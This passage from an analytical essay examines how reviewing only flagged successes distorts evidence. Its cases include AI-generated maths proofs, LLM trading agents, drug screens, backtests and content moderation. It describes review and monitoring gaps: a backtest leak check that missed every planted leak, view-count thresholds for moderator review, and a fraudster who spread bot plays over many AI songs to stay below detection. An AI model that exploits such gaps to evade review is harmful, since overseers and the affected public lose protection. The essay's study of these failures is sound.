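Experts also disagreed about what counts as a proof. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051 accepted it. The fifth rejected it because an important step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without enough detail. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the paper uses an answer from a different run. The experts thought none of the four new solutions merited a research paper on its own, although mathematicians and AI systems later generalised the solution to problem 1051 in a paper.

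### The other 488 answers

Feng and colleagues write that their team could not have evaluated answers to all 700 problems, because few people can judge them and each judgment takes a long time. The published grades cover only the answers the evaluator passed, so they do not show how many correct answers it rejected.

The paper, last updated in early February 2026, lists six Erdős problems that Aletheia had not solved but other AI systems had solved since the sweep. The 700 problems therefore included more that AI could solve. The evaluator may have rejected correct answers to these six, or Aletheia may never have produced any.

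The team would have learned more by also reading a random sample of the 488 unflagged answers. Reading 50 of them would have added about a quarter to the number of answers they read. If all 50 had been wrong, they could have said with 95% confidence that the unflagged pile held no more than 26 correct answers. That limit is weak, given that the flagged pile yielded only 13 useful ones. Reading 200 and finding none correct would have lowered the limit to 5, but would have nearly doubled the reading.

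### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger set of results from an internal model. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, or about one family for every 11 problems. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent.

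Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, says about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes the notes in which OpenAI warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Liu adds that OpenAI revised another fourteen within days. The 17 withdrawn or revised papers are about 2% of the release, but this counts only errors that people found quickly in papers that few had yet read.

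A closer check of a few papers found errors much more often. Liu helped develop OSVerify, the verification method of Nie and colleagues. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of the eleven OpenAI preprints it examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusion of every paper still held. Mistakes therefore seem common and fatal ones much rarer, although eleven papers are too few to say how rare. Even if they had been a random sample, finding no fatal mistake among them would be compatible with a fatal mistake in up to 24% of papers.

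More checks of the same kind may not help. Liu and two colleagues had three leading AI systems check an early draft of their AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory. The systems found no errors in twelve rounds of checking. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the argument.

An error can also spread from paper to paper, as the sign error did. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the most prominent families. One paper in the release proves that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It has no formal version and relies on two other papers in the release, so a serious mistake in either of them could undermine the proof.

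Half of the 38 families came with a formal proof of their main result. One of these proofs shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points exactly one unit apart have different colours. Because the proof is formal, readers do not need to check it for sign errors.

OpenAI also released statistics on the number of problems it had tried, which is more than most companies give. But readers can't tell from a count what the unsuccessful attempts contained. A failed proof can include a sound and useful step, which other people can reuse only if they can read the proof. Xie describes taking a lemma, a smaller result used to prove a larger one, from a paper in the release about circuits three layers deep. In a separate manuscript, Xie used the lemma to prove a lower bound for circuits of every fixed depth from three up.

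Liu describes how Pharos, a research agent, spent 20 hours finding a new proof of a known theorem in geometry. Along the way it established 273 facts that its own checker accepted, and the final proof uses four of them. Most of the other 269 may be useless, but someone who read only the proof would not know they existed.

### What a proof checker cannot see

When a computer accepts a formal proof, the formal statement has been proved. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that acceptance does not show whether the statement captures the intended problem or whether the result is new.

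Experts often make mistakes when they translate a theorem into formal language. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems that people translated and reviewed by hand. AI models then audited every file and found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The dataset's creators fixed all of these problems before publishing. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

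A formal proof of a mistranslated statement is like Aletheia's 50 correct answers to the wrong question. It is easier to guard against, though, because a person has to check only the statement and the definitions behind it, however long the proof is. Liu puts OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, at about 230,000 lines of Lean. It shows that solutions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, but Liu points out that it does not settle the version without a force. Mathematicians also argued about whether the formal statement faithfully expressed the informal one. Rechecking the proof would not resolve that argument or a separate dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians, which Axios describes in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

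A title can also suggest a stronger result than the theorem proves. One paper in the October release has a computer-checked proof and the title "Beyond the square-root exponent for depth-three circuits". It concerns how large such circuits must be to compute a certain function of n bits. Earlier bounds had an exponent proportional to the square root of n. The new exponent grows faster, but Xie explains that the extra factor grows extremely slowly and that the theorem does not give a higher power of n. A reader who saw only the title and the mark of a successful check could easily expect a much larger advance.

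Credit is even harder to judge from a finished paper. For ten of its results, OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning. One of these results concerns the Vlasov–Maxwell equations, which describe charged particles moving in the fields they create. Xie found that the paper uses an idea closely related to earlier work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The reasoning summary cites that work six times, but the paper never mentions it. Another paper omits two earlier works named in its summary. These comparisons are provisional, since Xie used an AI model for the first reading and the literature search. Readers can easily confirm the omissions by comparing each paper with its summary, but they can make such comparisons for only ten results.

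### First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians challenged AI developers with First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own current research that they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* gives the company's attempts at all ten. Based on feedback from experts, OpenAI thought at least five were probably correct. It had also expected its answer to problem 2 to be right, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. Liu reports that Aletheia had six solutions accepted by a majority of assessors.

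Because OpenAI published all ten attempts, experts could also judge the ones it did not trust. If it had published only the six it initially thought were likely to be right, and five of those were correct, its success rate would have appeared to be 83% instead of 50%.

But a complete set of submissions can still omit failed attempts. For some problems, OpenAI's staff chose the best of several tries. They also sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, or asked it to expand a proof after experts commented. The company acknowledges that this process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. The ten answers show what the model and OpenAI's staff could produce together over a few days, but they don't show how often a single attempt would succeed.

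### Should developers report their failures?

In August 2026 OpenAI published a smaller set of proofs, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026) remarked on his blog that the company had not said how many problems it had tried without success. OpenAI gave a figure in October. By then an independent group of mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

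The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI refused because it wants to keep evaluating its internal models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't rerun the same model on the problems it failed to solve.

Feng and colleagues argue for reporting failures, and on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao, they prominently reported their count of flawed answers. They say that people who describe AI as "accelerating science" usually cite problems that AI solved faster than a person would have, and leave out the time experts spent checking wrong answers, tracking down subtle errors and searching for earlier sources.

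Even thousands of failed attempts elsewhere cast no doubt on a formal proof that a computer has checked, and anyone who needs the theorem can use it. The optimizer's curse does not apply either, because a proof checker's result is not a noisy score.

The failures matter for other questions, such as how much computing the method needs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If all 4,000 attempts used that much, the total would be about 32 hours for each of the 372 families. Failures also matter to anyone deciding whether to trust a proof that no computer has checked. A mathematician who receives a new answer from a system like Aletheia should know that 137 of 200 similar answers were fundamentally flawed, even though the evaluator had passed all 200.

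### When success is a measurement

In experimental work, the number of failures also affects how likely a success is to be real. DeepScientist, an AI system that Yixuan Weng and colleagues described in 2025, looks for better machine-learning methods. It came up with about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and ended with 21 that its makers counted as progress. A test that wrongly passed 2% of worthless ideas would pass about 22 out of 1,100 by chance.

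DeepScientist beat the best human-designed method by 184% on one of its three tasks, which is far too much for chance to explain. On another the gain was 1.9%, and for a result that small, readers need to know how many methods the system tried and whether anyone measured the winner again. The system ranked the other 3,900 or so ideas too low to test. An idea could also fail its test because the agent made a mistake in the code, and that failure isn't evidence against the idea.

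The best-known dispute over automated experiments concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. It mixes powders, heats them and takes an X-ray pattern of the product. Software identifies the compounds from the pattern, and the run counts as a success if the target makes up more than half of the product. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described them as new.

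In 2024, Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reviewed the A-Lab's claimed successes and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found that the automatic analysis of X-ray patterns was unreliable. They also found that the computer predictions behind the targets gave every element its own fixed positions in the crystal, although in real crystals different elements often share positions. About two thirds of the supposedly new materials were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. Like many of Aletheia's answers, they were real results that others had already published.

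Ceder replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. The critics could find these errors because the A-Lab team had published its X-ray data. The team could also examine every target that the A-Lab failed to make, because there were only 17, and it attributed 11 of the failures to slow chemical reactions.

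### Drug screening

For decades, drug researchers have used automated screens in which people review only the successes. In a typical screen, robots test hundreds of thousands of compounds against a protein, often once each and at a single concentration. Chemists then retest only the hits, the compounds whose effect passed a threshold.

In 2008, Kerim Babaoglu, Brian Shoichet and colleagues published an unusually thorough follow-up of one screen. They had tested 70,563 compounds against beta-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin, and found 1,274 hits. About 95% of the hits were false positives whose molecules had clumped into tiny particles that disable proteins indiscriminately. The effect disappeared when the researchers added detergent. Of the 70 hits that remained, 25 belonged to the same chemical family as penicillin, which chemists already knew to act on the enzyme.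 Another 12 reacted with many different proteins, and the other 33 either formed clumps after all or gave results that did not repeat. None of the 1,274 hits was the kind of new, specific and reversible inhibitor the researchers were looking for.

Repeating the screen would have missed most of the false hits, because a compound that forms clumps once will usually do so again under the same conditions. The researchers needed a different kind of test, and adding detergent was a cheap one.

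The researchers also went back to the compounds that the screen had passed over. They used a computer model of how well each molecule would fit the enzyme to choose 16 from the same library, and tested these at higher concentrations. Two were genuine but modest inhibitors. The screen had therefore missed at least two inhibitors while flagging about 1,200 compounds that only appeared to work. Because the researchers did not choose the 16 at random, the results can't be used to estimate how many more the screen missed.

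Testing each compound at several concentrations makes such misses less likely. In 2006 James Inglese and colleagues tested more than 60,000 compounds this way, using at least seven concentrations of each. This required at least seven times as many tests as a single-concentration screen, but robots did most of the extra work.

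## Evidence from trading

Trading firms, like drug companies, can test thousands of ideas and follow up only the best. They usually evaluate an idea with a backtest, which runs a trading rule on past prices and adds up what it would have earned. A simple rule might be to buy a share whenever its average price over the past 50 days rises above its average over the past 200. New prices arrive every day, so researchers can compare a rule's backtest with what it went on to earn.

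Firms often judge a backtest by its Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) ÷ volatility

The risk-free rate is what a safe investment such as a short-term government bill pays, and volatility is the standard deviation of the returns. A rule that returns 8% a year with a volatility of 10%, while bills pay 3%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The US stock market's long-run ratio is roughly 0.4, so a ratio of 1 looks very good.

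A computer can backtest a trading rule in seconds. Finding out whether the rule works takes months of new prices or real money, and someone has to check the data and trading costs and judge whether the rule makes economic sense. Firms therefore have good reason to look closely only at rules that backtest well.

### How few tries it takes

The Sharpe ratio of a rule with no skill averages zero, but it varies by luck, with a standard deviation of about 1/√y when measured over y years, or 0.45 for five years. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, combine this with the formula for the expected best of N such rules. On average, the best of 45 independent rules scores about 2.24 standard deviations above zero, which with five years of prices is a Sharpe ratio of about 1 (2.24 × 0.45). With two years of prices, trying seven rules is enough to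 expect that ratio. With ten years, it takes about 700, which a computer can still test easily.

Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of daily prices at random and searched them for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day of the month to trade, how long to hold, when to cut a loss, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall, which made 8,800 combinations. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The prices contained no pattern to find, yet a test that ignored the other 8,799 combinations put the probability that the rule's true ratio was below zero at less than 1%. Many of the rules were nearly identical, so the search amounted to fewer than 8,800 independent tries. The formula predicts a ratio of about 1.27 for the best of 100 independent rules.

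A rule chosen this way can lose money. In simulations by Bailey and colleagues where gains tended to reverse later, the rules with the best backtests lost the most afterwards. They conclude that a good backtest can be a sign of future losses. However, they built the reversal into the simulations, so we can't infer from them how often it happens in real markets.

The same noise hides good rules. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 rules on five years of prices and keeps those with a measured Sharpe ratio above 1. Fifty of them have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and the rest are worthless. On average, about 12 worthless rules and 7 good ones would pass, and nobody would look at the other 43 good ones. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 would recover about 18 of those, but it would also let in about 113 more worthless rules.

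### Counting the discarded trials

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a correction for this kind of selection. It compares the winner with a hurdle, which is the best score to expect from the same number of independent rules with no skill:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(observed Sharpe ratio − hurdle) ÷ standard error]

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, so the result lies between 0 and 1. A value close to 1 means the winner did much better than luck and selection would explain. The standard error also allows for returns that don't follow a bell curve. A rule that makes small, steady profits and very occasionally takes a huge loss can have an excellent Sharpe ratio until that loss occurs.

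The table applies the formula to a backtest with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily prices, assuming that returns follow a bell curve.

| Independent rules tried | Hurdle | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | above 0.99 |
| 45 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.54 |

A reviewer who looked at only the winning rule would see the same record in all three cases. Yet the evidence for the rule ranges from very strong to almost worthless, depending entirely on the discarded trials. The *deflated_sharpe_ratio* function in fynance, a financial software package, has default settings for the shape of the returns but none for the number of trials, which the user must supply.

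The number of independent trials is often hard to determine. Near-duplicate trading rules should count for less than independent ones, so even a researcher who kept a full log has to estimate the number. Outsiders usually have no log, and Bailey and colleagues write that researchers almost never report how many configurations they tried.

### What backtested rules earned afterwards

Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. In *All that glitters is not gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of later performance. Backtest Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later results (R² < 0.025, or a correlation below 0.16). The gap between backtest and later performance was also larger for algorithms that users had backtested more often, as expected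 from the optimizer's curse.

The correlation is weak partly because the follow-up was short. Over six months, luck alone gives an annualized Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 1, even knowing every true ratio would have explained only a third of the variation. Wiecki and colleagues' machine-learning model, which used many features of each backtest, still explained 17% of the variation among algorithms left out of its training data. Volatility and the largest fall from a peak were more informative than the Sharpe ratio.

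Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) describes a study in which Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez examined 215 strategies that investment banks had sold to clients. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73% lower in live operation than in its backtest, and the drop was larger for complex strategies than for simple ones.

Later returns can also fall because other investors discover the same opportunity and trade it away. *Avoiding Overfit Bias*, a post on Quantopian's forum, argues that this was unlikely to explain failures there, because algorithms with excellent backtests usually failed as soon as anyone tested them on new prices.

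### Published predictors of stock returns

In 2016, R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff separated the effect of statistical bias from the effect of investors trading on published findings. They studied 97 characteristics that academic papers had reported as predictors of stock returns, such as a company's recent share-price gains. Compared with the period the original researchers studied, returns from trading on these predictors were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Few investors would have known about a predictor before its publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the part due to statistical bias. They attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who read the papers and traded on them.

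Published predictors therefore held up much better than Quantopian's algorithms. One likely reason is that academics often use several decades of data. The best of 100 worthless rules has an expected Sharpe ratio of 0.4 over 40 years, compared with 1.1 over five years.

Researchers still disagree about how many published predictors are real. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang tested 452 of them and reported in 2020 that 65% failed a standard significance test when they limited the influence of very small companies. In 2023, Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen studied 153 factors, which are portfolios built to profit from such predictors, and found that about four in five of those with significant results in the original papers could be replicated. Their rate is higher partly because it leaves out variables that the original researchers never found to be significant. Most factors also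 worked in a new dataset covering 93 countries. That is strong evidence against pure luck, because a pattern found in random noise in American prices should not reappear elsewhere.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen's findings are compatible with the decline that McLean and Pontiff measured. A factor that earned 5% a year in the original paper and 2.1% after publication has lost 58% of its return, but it still makes money. Jensen and his co-authors count a factor as replicated if its return is reliably above zero, even if it is well below the published figure. Before deciding, they use a statistical model to pull every estimate towards zero, much as the shrinkage formula does, so they expect real factors to do worse on new data. An investor can reasonably believe that most of these factors are real and that nearly all of the published returns are too high.

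### Funds that open only after doing well

Selection can also happen after real trading. In fund incubation, an investment company starts several funds privately, waits a year or more, and opens only some of them to the public, which can then advertise their private records. Richard Evans found in 2010 that US mutual funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5 percentage points a year after adjusting for risk. Once they opened, they attracted more money than other new funds, but their performance advantage disappeared.

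Luck could produce a lead of that size. If chance alone gave each fund's yearly return a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of three equally good funds would finish about 3.4 points above average. An auditor who checked all of that fund's trades would find nothing wrong, because every return would be genuine. A customer would need to know about the other two funds to judge whether luck could explain the lead. Evans showed that researchers who study fund performance can remove the bias by leaving out each fund's early returns, without having to find the funds that never opened.

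Bailey and colleagues describe a fraud that works in the same way. A manager emails market forecasts to many people, telling half that prices will rise next month and half that they will fall. He repeats this each month, writing only to those who received the correct forecast the month before. If he starts with 10,240 people, ten of them will have received ten correct forecasts in a row after ten months. Fund companies may have innocent reasons for closing funds that do badly, but Bailey and colleagues point out that this affects expectations in the same way as hiding failed experiments.

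### Language models as traders

Since 2023, researchers have built agents that use a language model to choose what to buy based on prices and news. Several early papers reported returns well above the market, but from very small tests. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, note that one agent, FinMem, was tested by its developers on five stocks for six months, and another on only three stocks for three months. Such tests often use famous winners such as Tesla. FinMem's developers reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla, but when Li, Kim and colleagues reran it over roughly the same period, they got 0.40 with GPT-4o and 0.93 with a smaller model.

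They then built FINSABER, a backtesting system that covers 2004 to 2024 and chooses stocks from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including some that later failed. With stocks chosen at random, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent, another language-model trader, and −0.25 for FinMem. After the researchers adjusted for market-wide movements, neither agent's returns showed significant skill. The agents probably also had an unfair advantage, because their language models may have been trained on text about much of this period.

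A longer backtest can't remove that advantage, since the model may remember every year in it. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five agents running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared two half-years in which the market rose by about 13% to 14%, one in 2021 and one in 2024. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower. This fits the idea that the agents had been relying on memory, but the two half-years could differ in many other ways. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) has the same problem, because it also treats a fall in excess return between two periods as a sign of memory. The figures in *Profit Mirage* don't support its claim that returns collapsed to "a statistical zero", because 28% to 50% of the return remained.

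More recent models have not clearly beaten the market either. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 review, describes a benchmark on prices from March to July 2025 in which most language-model agents failed to beat buying and holding. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports 91 runs of six models on US prices from 2020, 2022 and January to November 2026. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the market and common investment styles would have earned. No run had a significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents' individual trades did about as well as trades in random stocks from the same sector on the same day.

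A single run is too noisy to reveal modest skill, but the average over all 91 runs shows little sign of any. Wang tested small and mid-sized models, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. Public tests may also miss successes, because a firm whose agent reliably beat the market would have good reason to keep it secret.

Wang's results complicate the explanation based on memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had memorized individual stocks' moves in 2022 well. Without any data, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its training cut-off. Yet its forecasts were no better with real company names than with disguised ones. A model can apparently memorize past prices without using them to trade, though GPT-4o may have behaved differently in the agents that Li, Zeng and colleagues tested.

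### Choosing the best run, and backtests that see the future

Language models also give developers an easy new way to select favorable results, because the same agent trades differently each time it runs. Two runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten such runs would finish about 7 points above the average. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged a 7.8% return in 2026 when company names were hidden, while an S&P 500 fund returned 12.1%. A developer who ran it ten times and published only the best run could expect to report about 15%.

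The same caution applies to Wang's finding that a simple trend-following rule beat every agent in 2020 and 2026. The rule returned 19.0% in 2026, but it was one of five textbook rules in the comparison. The other four returned between −6.5% and 4.9%, and someone choosing a rule in January would not have known which one to pick.

Other false successes come from faults in the backtest. Wang tested a rule that bought a stock for one day after good company news and bet against it after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But many of the headlines had come out in the evening, after the closing price that the backtest used as the purchase price. When Wang used the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. Repeating the original backtest on another year would not have exposed the fault,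 because matching by date inflated next-day returns for earnings news and company forecasts in all three periods studied.

Wang's benchmark includes an automatic check for this kind of leak. The check replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then tests whether anything the agent saw up to that day has changed. But the agents traded only every fifth day, and in the 2026 data none of the chosen days was a trading day. When Wang planted leaks that lasted a day or less, the check missed every one in the 2026 runs. After Wang moved the checks to trading days, they caught all 48 planted leaks. A developer who hadn't planted any leaks could have taken the earlier passes as proof that the backtest was clean.

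Some agents now find their own data and write their own backtests, which gives them more chances to make such mistakes. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) tests these agents and fails any run that uses information from after the decision. It checks for this with ordinary programs and cites earlier work in which language-model auditors flagged clean backtests as rigged.

Even in a correct backtest, returns can improve for a reason the developer didn't intend. In one of Wang's studies, adding four risk rules to the agents' instructions raised their returns by 7.3 points on average, although the 95% interval ran from −0.7 to 14.5. Nearly all of the gain came from how much stock the agents held and when, and about one point came from choosing better stocks. A reviewer who saw only the higher return might conclude that the agents had become better at picking stocks.

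### Knight Capital's unread emails

Software that trades with real money can do damage that no backtest would reveal. Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an October 2013 order.

Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was launching that day. The code reused a flag, a marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares the system had bought or sold, so Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete. In late July 2012, a technician missed one of the eight servers when installing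 the new code, and nobody checked the installation.

When the market opened, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

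Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, Knight's own systems sent a group of employees 97 automated emails that mentioned the order-routing software and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC called them a potential opportunity to find and fix the problem before trading began.

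No evaluator was choosing which results people would read, so this was not success-triggered review. The case does show that keeping a full trace isn't enough to prevent harm if nobody has the job of reading it. It is weaker evidence that reading the emails would have saved the company. Within an hour and a half, someone would have had to recognise the name of a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, work out why it mattered and correct the server. The message is also much easier to pick out in hindsight. If similar emails arrived every day and were nearly always harmless, the prevalence effect suggests that even a conscientious reader might have overlooked them.

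An automatic limit could have stopped the orders even if nobody was paying attention. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

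## Evidence from content publishing and moderation

Social media platforms measure a post's success by how many people watch or share it. Some also use that number to choose which posts human moderators check, although moderators look for harm rather than quality. Publishers and advertisers use similar numbers to decide which text to keep.

### When popularity triggers review

TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed with California's attorney general, describes how it moderates videos. Software checks every video before it appears, removes clear violations and sends doubtful cases to a moderator. The rest go live. If one of them gets many views, the software may send it to a moderator, because harmful videos can spread quickly. Moderators also handle user reports and appeals. TikTok describes the same practice on its website for users outside the US.

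The report doesn't say how many views a video needed before it was sent to a moderator, but Andrew Kaung, a former safety analyst at TikTok, told the BBC in 2024 that the number had at one point been 10,000. A harmful video that the software missed and nobody reported could therefore get almost 10,000 views before a moderator saw it.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks posts for human review by how severe the harm could be, how fast people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break the rules, according to its Transparency Center. A dangerous post can therefore get attention before it becomes popular, if software or a user has flagged it.

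TikTok told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that 99% of the content it removes has fewer than 10,000 views at the time. In a separate statement, TikTok supported its claim of accuracy by saying that it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025. Both figures cover only content that TikTok removed, so neither shows how much violating content it missed. The restoration rate is only a rough measure of precision, because some people never appeal when TikTok wrongly removes their videos.

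Some internal estimates of what TikTok missed became public by accident. NPR's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) describes documents from a Kentucky lawsuit that reporters could read by copying and pasting the blacked-out text. TikTok had estimated "leakage", the share of rule-breaking content it failed to remove, at 35.71% for content normalising paedophilia and 33.33% for sexual solicitation of minors. The samples may have been tiny, since 5 misses out of 14 rounds to 35.71%. TikTok said the lawsuit took outdated documents out of context.

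### Harm in posts that few people see

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. Facebook reported that the video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 by the time the company removed it. No user reported it until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. In the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload.

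A threshold of 10,000 views would have missed the original video and any copy that stayed below 10,000 views, even if the copies' combined views exceeded that number. Once Facebook had the video, its software could look for matching copies regardless of how many views each had.

Private messages can cause serious harm even though they have no public view count. In India in 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp, and mobs killed more than 20 people. A WhatsApp group could hold at most 256 members at the time, and the company could not read the encrypted messages. WhatsApp responded by limiting how many chats a user could forward a message to at once, which slows a rumour without anyone having to identify it.

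In TikTok's group chats, group moderators can ban people and any member can report a message. These measures protect a member who objects, but they do little when everyone in the group wants the harmful material. According to an internal TikTok presentation quoted by RTÉ, humans moderated 0.25% of comments, although software screens comments too.

### Billions of plays spread over many songs

The US prosecution of Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, shows how a large total can stay hidden when each item contributes only a small share. The indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), describes how he used automated accounts to play his own songs billions of times and collect the royalties. Streaming services looked for songs with suspicious numbers of plays. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," Smith wrote to a partner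 in 2019. He obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and spread the plays among them.

WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million plays in a single month of 2023. That many plays would make one song an enormous hit, but spread evenly over 200,000 songs, they come to about 13 plays per song per day. If the threshold for review were 10,000 plays a month, spreading the plays evenly over about 8,100 songs would have kept every song below it.

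Several organisations did become suspicious. In 2018 one of Smith's distributors warned him about a song, and later that year it planned to withdraw his music after reports from several stores. A streaming service accused him of fraud in 2019, but he denied it and carried on. In 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, the non-profit body that pays songwriters for US streams, stopped his payments. The indictment doesn't specify what exposed him, but spreading plays over more songs doesn't reduce the total owed to one person. A reviewer who added up plays by payee would have been much more likely to notice than one who looked at songs separately.

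Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and must forfeit $8 million, according to The Washington Times (2026). The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) announced his sentence on 6 October. Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reports that some businesses openly sell streaming fraud as a service.

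Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer, a French streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks attract only 1% to 3% of plays, partly because Deezer doesn't recommend them. Up to 85% of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Even if AI tracks had 3% of all plays that year, they would account for only about a third of the fraud. Most fake plays must have gone to other music, or to AI tracks that Deezer failed to recognise.

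Deezer's software checks the sound of each track without waiting for it to become popular. Deezer says the software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At 90,000 AI tracks a day, it would miss about 180 daily. The miss rate could be higher for music from a new generator that Deezer hasn't tested. Human listeners would be a poor substitute, since 97% of people in a Deezer survey could not tell two AI songs and one human song apart.

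Listeners may not know what is in their own collections either. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users believed they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one such track. These are different groups, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many listeners would never think to complain.

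### Estimating harm from a random sample of views

Meta and YouTube also measure harm by taking a random sample of views, whether or not the content was flagged. Reviewers check what the person saw, and the companies calculate the share of views that showed rule-breaking content. Meta calls this share prevalence, and YouTube calls it the violative view rate. YouTube's rate was 0.16% to 0.18% in the last quarter of 2020.

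The rate is

view-weighted rate = views of harmful posts ÷ views of all posts

A post with 100,000 views therefore counts 1,000 times as much as one with 100 views.

| | Posts | Views per post | Harmful posts | Views of harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Little-seen | 990,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 990,000 |

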